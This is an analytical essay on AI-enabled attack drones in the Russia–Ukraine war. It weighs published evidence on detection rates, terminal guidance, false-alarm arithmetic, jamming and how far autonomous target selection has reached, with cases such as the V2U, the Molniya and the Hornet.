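Vezha, the part of Delta that analyses live video, has the clearest published detection figure. In The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says the software detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware and takes about 2.2 seconds. That would greatly help someone watching several video feeds. But Tsvok doesn't explain how anyone counted the 30 percent it missed, or say how often it marked a shed or a wreck by mistake.

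Vezha can use large computers on the ground. Detection on the drone itself is harder, and the sources disagree about its range. CSIS found that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both may be right, because some kits come with their own digital camera while many FPV drones carry a cheap analogue one. A user quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* supports the longer range, describing software that puts a square round a target a kilometre away, which the pilot may not see.

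Classification is cruder. Kate Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* in 2025 that software could not even distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. The founder of Lancelot Systems, the German company that expects to match the best pilots, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In the demonstration, the percentages were scores that the software gave to its own guesses, not a measured accuracy rate. A model can give high scores to guesses that are mostly wrong, so only a test against known targets would show how far to trust them.

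Some drones home in on a target without classifying it. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, follows whatever contrasting, moving shape its operator has marked. According to CSIS, its basic homing system cannot recognise an armoured vehicle as such. It would presumably follow a tractor too, so only the operator classifies the target.

### Selecting the target

Evidence from Ukraine consistently shows that people still select targets. CSIS found in 2025 that engagement decisions "remain squarely in the human domain". The KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still described AI in Ukrainian systems as mainly human-in-the-loop. Tsvok takes the same approach in a 2026 LB.ua interview headlined *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy"). The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that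 Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select targets, because they spend so much time flying over Russian cities.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a reason to reassure foreign allies, but front-line developers, who have less reason to do so, give the same account. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* also calls full autonomy rare and finds that autonomy is used mostly for guidance and navigation.

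The operator's role is less clear in Russian drones. In an April 2026 study, CSIS treated the V2U, which selects its own targets, as the exception and the Molniya as a drone whose operator selects them. But a Molniya that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July had selected its own target, according to an analysis of the debris reported in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). In August, The Strategist reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, had written on Telegram that new Molniyas recognise targets on board and that Russia was already using them extensively. A drone that recognises targets may still leave the selection to its operator, and nobody has published a count of how many Molniyas only recognise targets and how many also select them. Still, a statement about Russian drones that was accurate in April may have been out of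 date by December.

### Lock and terminal guidance

Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, demonstrated its guidance module to CSIS using a moving truck as the target. The pilot finds the truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software takes over the controls. One algorithm tracks the truck's image from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. If the radio link drops, both keep running because neither uses it.

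The pilot is in the loop until the switch, and roughly on the loop afterwards for as long as the link lasts. With VGI-9, for example, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a thinly armoured part of a tank. Once the link fails, the pilot is out of the loop for steering, although a human has already selected the target.

The last phase covers 100 to 1,000 metres according to Breaking Defense (2025), and several hundred metres according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A car could pull in front of the truck in that time, but the pilot has seen the actual target moments earlier. By contrast, a drone that flies off for half an hour to look for targets depends on a person's judgment about an entire area.

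The lock can also fail. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a line of trees can confuse them. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Fourth Law's later software is meant to recognise the vehicle itself as it passes through shade. Even a good lock usually brings the drone within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", which is enough to hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest spot.

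It can be hard for outside observers to tell whether a person or software steered a drone. A Lancet operator said in an interview that a feature called "Ira" takes over during the final approach. When Russian reports credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, CSIS asked Ukrainian specialists to look at the footage, and they thought the Lancet manoeuvred as though a person was flying it. Claims of autonomous hits that rest on video alone therefore deserve some suspicion, whichever side makes them.

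### Confirming the damage

Ukrainian units have a strong incentive to film their attacks because they earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Zelenskyy said the military records every strike, according to the Ukrainian president's website. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that Fedorov counted 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video.

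It is unclear how much of the checking is automated. LB.ua reports that AI takes part in everything from recognising targets to assessing damage, but its role in assessing damage could be anything from picking out useful clips to deciding whether a tank is out of action. Terminal guidance may even add to the checking work. A drone that has lost its link cannot transmit footage of its own impact, so another drone has to film it if the unit wants its points.

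### How much terminal guidance helps

These recordings could show how much terminal guidance improves an attack if someone compared launches with and without it, against similar targets and under similar jamming. No such comparison is public, and the available figures come mostly from manufacturers and interviews.

| Source of the figure | Without terminal guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law, on its TFL-1 module | Not stated | Success two to five times higher, for 10 to 20 percent more cost per drone |
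| The Fourth Law, preliminary results from one brigade | 20 percent hit their targets | 80 percent |
| CSIS, from interviews | 10 to 20 percent | 70 to 80 percent |
| CSIS, for highly skilled pilots | 30 to 50 percent | Not stated |

The increase in CSIS's figures from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement, though CSIS summarises it as three- to fourfold. If the best pilots also reached 70–80 percent, their improvement would be at most about 2.5-fold. It makes sense that the least skilled pilots would gain the most, because the software replaces flying skill. Training on such systems takes between 30 minutes and a day.

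The hit rate also depends on whether it is measured per launch or per lock. Suppose that jamming, weather and breakdowns stop half of all drones before the pilot can lock on. Then even perfect terminal guidance would bring only half of them to a target, and a module that hits 80 percent of the time after a lock would succeed in 40 percent of launches. CSIS also reports that one or two drones now achieve what used to take eight or nine, which suggests that its 70 to 80 percent refers to launches. If so, no more than about a quarter of the drones can be failing before the lock. That is hard to reconcile with what manufacturers told the Institute for the Study of War. They said that Russian jammers along the front line made it difficult to keep contact with a drone after launch, and that Ukrainian pilots struggled to get quadcopters with terminal guidance software within range of a target.

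Soldiers have been less enthusiastic than makers. Bohdan, a pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. In the closest thing to an independent test, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government programme for military technology, tested terminal guidance from seven makers on moving ground targets in September 2026. Six makers' systems passed and were recommended for purchase, according to *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026). The headline translates as "AI drones find and destroy targets themselves", but the trial covered only the final guidance. The passes are good evidence that the products work on a test range, but the trial didn't measure hit rates under fire. Azhnyuk, who has the most favourable figures, has himself called for standard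 benchmarks of battlefield performance.

The military has good reason to buy the modules without waiting for better data. A $500 drone that hits its target 20 percent of the time costs $2,500 per hit. If a module adds 20 percent to the price and only doubles the success rate, the cost per hit falls to $1,500. The module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the success rate by more than a fifth, to above 24 percent, so it could be worth buying even if its makers exaggerate badly.

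One pilot still flies one drone, but if CSIS is right that one or two drones replace eight or nine, the pilot needs about a sixth as many flights to destroy each target. Ukraine has not used such savings to reduce its number of pilots. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Безпілотники перетнули позначку в мільйон уражених цілей від початку року* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Ukraine's drone units had hit more than a million verified targets since the start of the year, more than in the whole of 2025. More drones probably explain much of the increase, but it fits Bradshaw and colleagues' point that people tend to use efficiency gains to do more.

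### From a rarity to standard equipment

The two best-known studies of the subject, both from the first half of 2025, reached sceptical conclusions. CSIS concluded that AI improved particular functions but that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000, or about 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War found in June that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. It cites CSIS among its sources for this, so the two studies are not entirely independent. It also noted that both armies had turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed.

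Terminal guidance then spread quickly. By the autumn of 2025, the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly for terminal guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones to 2026, when Ukraine began using them against supply convoys far behind the front. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, judged in July that Russian jamming had not kept pace. Tsvok told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front.

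Russia took a similar course with the cheaper Molniya. CSIS found that every mass-produced version has basic terminal guidance by default. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which cost far more.

The Institute for the Study of War's judgment was reasonable when it appeared. Its finding about scale was out of date within months, but its finding about target selection has held up longer. A forecaster who treated "AI drones" as a single technology would have been too pessimistic about automated steering or too optimistic about automated target selection.

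No published figure shows what share of drones or strikes used terminal guidance in 2026. Ukraine planned to make 7 million drones that year, after making at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, but these totals do not separate drones with guidance software from those without. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that virtually all of the country's technological weapons had elements of AI, but that could include a camera that only steadies its picture. The Snake Island Institute's *Def Tech by the Numbers* (2026) reports that front-line units do much of their own modification, which is rarely documented publicly.

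Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. A pilot connected to the drone by cable normally keeps the picture until impact, so has much less need of software to finish the attack. In that force, at least, a person probably still steers most drones all the way to the target.

### Why software struggles to select targets

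Following an object that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding the right object unaided. One reason is that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels across, as a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press. With a basic camera that has a 90-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about a metre and a half of ground at 500 metres, so a seven-metre tank is four or five pixels long and a standing soldier is narrower than one pixel. At 100 metres, the same tank is about 22 pixels long. A zoom lens would help, but the camera would cover less of the ground the drone has to search.

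Software that has learned a landscape in summer may also fail to recognise it under snow. In a test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a D4, a cheap one-way drone that was searching for a car using pictures taken by another aircraft. According to the Kyiv Independent, the D4 strayed off course for some 20 minutes, a long time for an armed drone, before correcting itself. It eventually found the car without the operators touching the controls.

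Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery to make real targets harder to identify. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the aircraft would no longer match stored images. The CSIS report is inconsistent about how well AI copes with such measures. Its summary says the software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but a later passage says decoys confuse both algorithms and people. Developers constantly retrain the models on new footage, which suggests that any advantage the software has is temporary.

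Ukraine has more than two million hours of footage for this, according to DroneXL, but much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. People still have to find and label the useful footage, which is among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. The Unmanned Systems Forces officer who described software missing tanks that pilots could see also told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's training models were "not good right now".

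A better computer would solve some of these problems, but an attack drone normally flies only once. More processing power adds cost, weight and battery drain, which reduces the drone's range or the explosives it can carry. Russia has still put a capable processor in the V2U, so claims that small drones cannot carry enough computing power seem too strong. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day. That is a small number compared with the thousands of ordinary FPV drones, but it shows that the V2U is more than a laboratory experiment.

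### Ten targets among a thousand objects

Even software that seems accurate can be wrong about half of the objects it selects when real targets are scarce. For example, an area might contain 10 enemy vehicles and 1,000 other objects, such as farm machinery, wrecks, sheds, civilian cars and friendly trucks. Software that detects 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for targets would select 9 enemy vehicles and 10 other objects. If drones attacked everything the software selected, fewer than half of the attacks would be on enemy vehicles.

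The share of correct selections is

correct share = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)

The second part of the denominator lowers the ratio most, because there are so many more other objects. The example below uses invented numbers to show which changes help most.

| Situation | Correct selections | False selections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
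| Software alone | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Software that detects every target | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1 percent | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| A person rejects 9 of the false alarms and, by mistake, 1 real target | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| An area with only 50 other objects | 9 | 0.5 on average | 95% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves the result far more than perfect detection would, so Tsvok's figure of 70 percent, even if exact, is not enough to judge whether Vezha could select targets alone. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is plausible. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, claim a rate of 1.6 percent, according to The Decoder, though they may count false alarms differently. Ukraine can let Zvook raise the alarm automatically because a false alert only prompts crews to switch on a radar, which wastes some electricity and may reveal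 the radar's position.

The human check works well in the table because the person removes most of the false alarms while wrongly rejecting one real target. This requires knowing something the software does not, such as where friendly units are or what was parked in that field yesterday. Someone who sees only the same five pixels may do no better than the software. With 100,000 other objects in view, the software would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost three hours. If a tired operator approved everything, the share of correct attacks would fall back to what the software achieved alone.

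The alternative is to choose the area carefully. If it contains no civilians or friendly troops, there are usually fewer objects to confuse the software, as in the last row of the table. Mistakes also matter less. Even if the area still held all 1,000 other objects, but they were all wrecks and empty sheds, the 10 false selections would kill nobody and waste 10 drones, or $5,000 at $500 each. A commander might gladly pay that for nine enemy vehicles. Someone then judges the area as a whole instead of each target, and has to be right that it will contain no civilians or friendly troops for as long as the drones are in the air.

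## What happens when jamming cuts the operator off

When jamming cuts the link to a drone, its operator cannot choose its target, approve its attack or call it back. This is the most serious reason to doubt that human supervision of attack drones will last. A drone that needs permission to attack becomes useless without the link, while one that can select its own target can still attack. Drones that select their own targets should therefore be more useful to an army under heavy jamming, even if its officers would prefer to keep people in charge.

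Jamming has already pushed both armies part of the way towards full autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War describes machine vision on drones as an adaptation to Russian jamming, which kept drones from reaching their targets. Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival", in a story NDTV ran as *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who advises President Zelenskyy, expects jamming of satellite navigation to cover all of Russia sooner or later, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Losing satellite navigation forces a drone to find its own way, which long-range drones already do, but a person can still choose the target before take-off.

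A shortage of troops adds to the pressure. Euromaidan Press reported in April 2026 that Ukraine was running out of soldiers, and NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, wants machines to do the fighting wherever possible. Drone crews are also targets. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) describes several days with a Ukrainian crew for whom nowhere within dozens of kilometres of the fighting was truly safe.

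These two pressures are weaker arguments for automatic target selection than jamming is. Someone still has to carry the drone and its catapult to a field and launch it, so letting software select the target does not remove that danger. Supervised drones can also save a lot of labour. By conservative estimates, the two operators Okunev visited made as many successful strikes in one day as a well-known drone brigade had made in a month the previous winter, while confirming their targets themselves.

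Jamming itself may matter less than the argument assumes. In Altman's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign* (2026), a drone officer from Ukraine's First Corps Azov estimates that jamming makes up about 10 percent of efforts to stop drones. Nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns make up much of the rest, and a drone that selects its own target is no better at getting through a net. But the officer's drones resist jamming unusually well, and the estimate is for supply roads far behind the front.

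### Four cases that people cite

If the argument is right, drones will start selecting targets without supervision. People who think this has happened usually cite four cases, which differ greatly in the decisions humans left to the software.

| Drone | Date | What people decided beforehand | What the software reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut | About mid-2024 | The route, the area and an order to attack anything in it | Which objects to attack |
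| Russian Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | 6 July 2026 | Which petrol station to fly to, and what kinds of object to look for | Which object at the station to hit |
| Russian V2U | Since spring 2025 | Where to fly and what kinds of target to look for | Which object to attack, unless an operator took over |
| Ukrainian Hornet | Since 2025 | Which stretch of road to search and which vehicles had priority | Which objects to highlight; whether it also selects targets is disputed |

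### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software found and attacked targets. The drones sent back no video and nobody could contact them, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If the account is accurate, no human selected the targets.

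Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarised a report by Ars Technica. Kokhanovskyy's team inferred that the quadcopters had killed them. That is plausible, but the sector was heavily contested, so the soldiers could have died in other ways, and nobody can check without video. Later accounts state the claim more firmly. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) changes "a couple" to "at least two" and gives no basis for the figure.

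Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. It dates the test to around mid-2024, whereas SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. But Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy, Aero Center's chief, also has a commercial interest in autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs humans only for the last step, and that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting.

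The test probably took place, because Ukrainian firms had all the necessary parts by 2024, but it is much less certain that the drones killed the two men. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the test, and the result gave it little reason to. Even if two of the ten drones killed one man each, the piloted drones found nobody killed by the other eight.

A similar dispute followed fighting in Libya in 2020. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) says a Turkish drone attacked retreating fighters there without any human decision. However, the UN panel behind the claim described a drone capable of this and did not establish that it had happened.

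### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better because investigators had wreckage to examine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case known in August. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined it and other Molniyas that had hit the city found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.

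The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computers are not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get them through resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The Russians had not encrypted the computer in the drone that struck the city, so Ukrainian specialists could examine its code and the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said the code showed the kinds of target the drone would attack.

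A drone with no antenna cannot receive commands, so nobody could have supervised its last minutes. The software's actions in those minutes are less clear. The Times photographed computers from two other drones and did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. All the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have an interest in exposing Russian conduct, though they did let reporters inspect some of the hardware.

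The Russian operators also handed less over to software in this case than the headlines suggested. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that they had sent the drone to a specific petrol station. The software then had to find something there to hit, such as a propane tank. Whether a human selected the target depends on whether the target was the station, which the operators chose, or the tank, which the software chose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim", but they also chose the place, which narrowed the software's choice far more than at Bakhmut.

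Target selection may not have caused the deaths. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and blew up near people who were sheltering. A drone with no AI could have crashed in the same way. But a pilot with a working camera might have climbed over the building, or seen the people and turned away, so the lack of a supervisor still matters. The case is good evidence that Russia sends drones nobody can stop into a city, but weak evidence of how well their software distinguishes a gas tank from a person.

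Ukrainian officials told the Times that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov. No deaths from them were known by August.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-documented drone in regular use that selects targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, based its 2025 description of the drone partly on the components found inside it, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* reports that the drone can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h with a 2.9 kg warhead. Its software may therefore be choosing among everything along tens of kilometres of road.

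The sources disagree about whether an operator can step in. HUR said a pilot could also fly the V2U manually over LTE, the mobile-phone network, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. CSIS wrote in April 2026 that Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us indicated that they lacked the parts needed for operator control. Both may be right if Russia removed the modem from later batches. A drone with a modem could fly with or without a human in the loop, and its wreckage would look the same either way. CSIS concluded only that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

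Russian forces send V2Us in groups of two to about six. Beskrestnov thinks the drones cooperate to some extent, and CSIS describes visual markings that seem to help them coordinate. HUR's description did not cover whether they cooperate.

According to Calibre Defence, the software can probably recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look unlike almost anything else near the front. But both armies also travel in ordinary cars and vans, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. Gwara Media reported that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. A petrol station is large, doesn't move and appears on any map, so the software can hit one much more easily than it can find troops. An army that relies on unsupervised drones may increasingly attack targets that are easy to recognise, including civilian ones.

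### The Hornet

The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan, a range of more than 100 km and a price of about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a republished France 24 investigation. It was developed by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded and financed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Ukrainian units use it to hunt trucks on Russian supply roads.

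People who have watched or flown Hornets say an operator approves the target. Okunev says the operator puts a cursor over a vehicle and gives a "confirm" command before the drone steers itself in. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, also reports in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* that software highlights objects and an operator approves the target. According to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers were still saying in October that people made the decision to attack. Cory Alpert wrote in the opinion article for The Straits Times that Hornets had hit targets around Mariupol "all without human intervention", but he did not explain how anyone knew.

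The Azov officer whom Altman interviewed said that the drone could recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that the corps' policy was for the operator "exclusively" to decide. Moments earlier, the officer had said that a person "usually" decided, and that the whole process could run without one "if necessary". The most obvious case in which that would be necessary is a lost link. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that a Hornet can pick out and attack a truck with no connection to its pilot, but that AI's precise role remained unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the piloting system. According to LB.ua, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has described another of the company's drones, the Bumblebee, as able to work under jamming with or without a pilot.

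Most of these accounts are consistent if the Hornet can select targets but Ukrainian units normally don't let it. Bradshaw and colleagues described this gap between ability and permission. The soldiers' accounts deserve more weight than Alpert's because they are first-hand, but soldiers have a reason to reassure Ukraine's allies. The dispute is about what Hornets do when the link fails, and published videos cannot settle it because footage from an attacking drone's own camera comes from flights on which the link worked.

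Approval can also be hasty. A Hornet's cameras pick out a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. At its top attack speed of about 200 km/h, the drone covers that distance in five to nine seconds. An operator can send it round for a second look, but Okunev's crew described days of launching from 5 a.m. until they reached their physical limits. No public figures show how often crews reject the targets the software highlights, so it is hard to tell whether they review them carefully or supervise in name only.

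### Ways to keep the operator connected

Jamming favours unsupervised drones only if armies can't protect the control link, and they have several ways to protect it. The simplest is to replace radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it, which carries video and the pilot's commands as light. Trench Art compares the V2U with these drones because neither has a control link that an enemy can jam.

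Enough cable for 10 km weighs roughly a kilogram with its spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can snag on a tree or snap, and it is impractical at the distances where Hornets operate. Each drone also still needs a pilot for the entire flight, so the cable saves no labour. Ukraine's National Guard has accepted these drawbacks for most of its drones, so its main response to jamming has been to keep the pilot.

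Relays and satellites work over longer distances. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian operators have added Starlink terminals to Hornet drones, along with modems that pass the signal from one drone to the next. This equipment adds weight and cost to an aircraft that flies once. It also makes the operator's control depend partly on an American company, SpaceX. When Altman asked whether Azov had needed SpaceX's permission, the officer referred the question to the government.

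Changing frequencies costs less in equipment but takes constant work. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 said that the Hornet's signal blends in with civilian Wi-Fi traffic, which Russian jammers don't target. Barros pointed out that a jammer covers only some frequencies, has limited range and cannot run around the clock. But the Azov officer said that frequencies that work today may all be jammed in a month, and thought every unit needed its own laboratory to modify its drones. Keeping one person in the loop can therefore require several technicians behind the front.

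An operator can also mark the target before the link fails and leave terminal guidance to finish the attack. Militarnyi reports that this defeats most jammers mounted on vehicles. It works if the drone's camera can see the target from outside the jammer's range, but if a stronger jammer cuts the link two kilometres away, the operator never sees a target to mark. Once the link is lost, nobody can stop the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

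Together, such adaptations have already reversed some of jamming's effects. For about three years, air defences and jamming had prevented both armies from using aircraft or drones to cut supply lines behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In 2025, the institute judged that Russia had probably begun to cut such lines to a limited degree, using adapted FPV drones and other one-way drones. Few of these drones selected their own targets.

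### A simple model

A small calculation shows when an army would gain by removing the operator. Suppose that a pilot has to steer all the way to impact, that the link survives the whole flight 30 percent of the time, and that the pilot hits the right target in 60 percent of flights with a working link. Then

success rate = link availability × pilot skill = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The numbers in this example are invented. Under jamming, a drone that selects its own target and succeeds in 25 percent of flights would do better than a remotely piloted one, even though the pilot is much better at finding and hitting targets. But if the operator needs the link only until the target is marked, the link might last long enough in 70 percent of flights. If the operator and software together succeed in 60 percent of those, the supervised drone does best, succeeding in 42 percent of all flights (0.7 × 0.6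 = 0.42).

| Type of drone | Calculation | Successes per 100 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | 0.3 × 0.6 | 18 |
| Software selects the target | Assumed | 25 |
| Operator marks the target, software finishes | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42 |
| As above, but software selects a target if the link fails before marking | 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 49.5 |

At these skill levels, supervision does better if the operator keeps the link for long enough in more than about 42 percent of flights (0.25 ÷ 0.6). The model may underestimate supervised drones. Its 18 percent success rate for piloted drones falls within the 10 to 20 percent that CSIS heard in interviews, but its 42 percent success rate for supervised drones is well below the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS reported for drones with automated guidance. Nobody has published a comparable rate for drones that select their own targets.

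The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the view that supervision will last. A one-way drone that has lost its link is usually lost anyway, so the army risks almost no extra equipment by letting it look for a target. The army can keep its operators and still switch on unsupervised target selection as a fallback. In the example, this raises the number of hits by 18 percent, and no human chooses the target in about one hit in seven. Jamming may therefore create exceptions to human supervision more than it eliminates operators, which would fit the Azov officer's "usually".

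The model's most serious omission is that it treats all failures alike, so a drone that crashes in a field counts the same as one that hits an ambulance. Suppose 10 of every 100 unsupervised drones attack civilians or friendly troops, piloted drones never do, and a commander considers each such attack bad enough to cancel out one success. The unsupervised drones' score falls from 25 to 15, below the piloted drones' 18. A commander who cares more than that about wrongful attacks would need a much better machine before switching to unsupervised drones, while one who doesn't care at all would switch sooner, so two armies facing the same jamming can make different decisions.

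The model also leaves out how many drones one person can launch. The Azov officer said that automation allows a crew to launch several at once. Suppose a supervised flight takes an operator half an hour, and the same person could launch six unsupervised drones in that time. In an hour, the operator would achieve 0.84 hits with two supervised drones or 3 hits with twelve unsupervised ones. At $6,000 per drone, each hit would cost about $14,300 with supervision and $24,000 without. An army short of drones should therefore keep the operator. Ukraine is short of people and makes millions of drones a year, so this consideration favours unsupervised selection there.

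In an intermediate arrangement, the drones would fly themselves and the operator would only confirm targets, so one person might handle four at a time. That would give 3.4 hits an hour, slightly more than the unsupervised drones, and a person would still approve each attack. But the operator-to-vehicle ratio would fall by three-quarters, and an operator watching four video feeds would have less time to notice a mistake.

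Finally, Russian crews have adapted by painting trucks with black and white stripes to confuse the Hornet's software. The operators Okunev met hinted that this made no difference, but if such tricks work on software and not on people, the assumed 25 percent will fall.

### How common unsupervised selection is

The only rough count is for the V2U. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, which is roughly 11,000 to 18,000 a year. If all of them selected their own targets, they would make up around one percent of launches or less, since Russia also launched thousands of ordinary FPV drones a day. So unsupervised target selection was already routine for a small part of Russia's drone force in 2025, unless operators were flying many of the V2Us over the mobile network.

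The new Molniyas have probably raised that share since then, by an unknown amount. Reports about larger Russian drones conflict. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the Geran-4, introduced in 2026, as finding and striking targets on its own. But Beskrestnov said in September that it was still "a question of time" before Shaheds, the family that includes the Geran drones, used AI to identify targets. In a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) cite intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can choose what to attack. Such reports are better evidence of what a weapon can do than of how often it does it.

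The public evidence on Ukraine consists of Kokhanovskyy's account, the tests in Crimea and a fallback mode on some drones that units may or may not use. Ukraine awards crews points for filmed hits, which gives them a practical reason to avoid unsupervised attacks. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave no operator logs or footage, so the true number could be higher than the public record suggests.

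Most attacks are probably still supervised. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating there within a few years. At the reported launch rate, Russia would already have been launching about a thousand V2U drones a month in 2025.

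## Defensive weapons with automatic modes and the people who watch them

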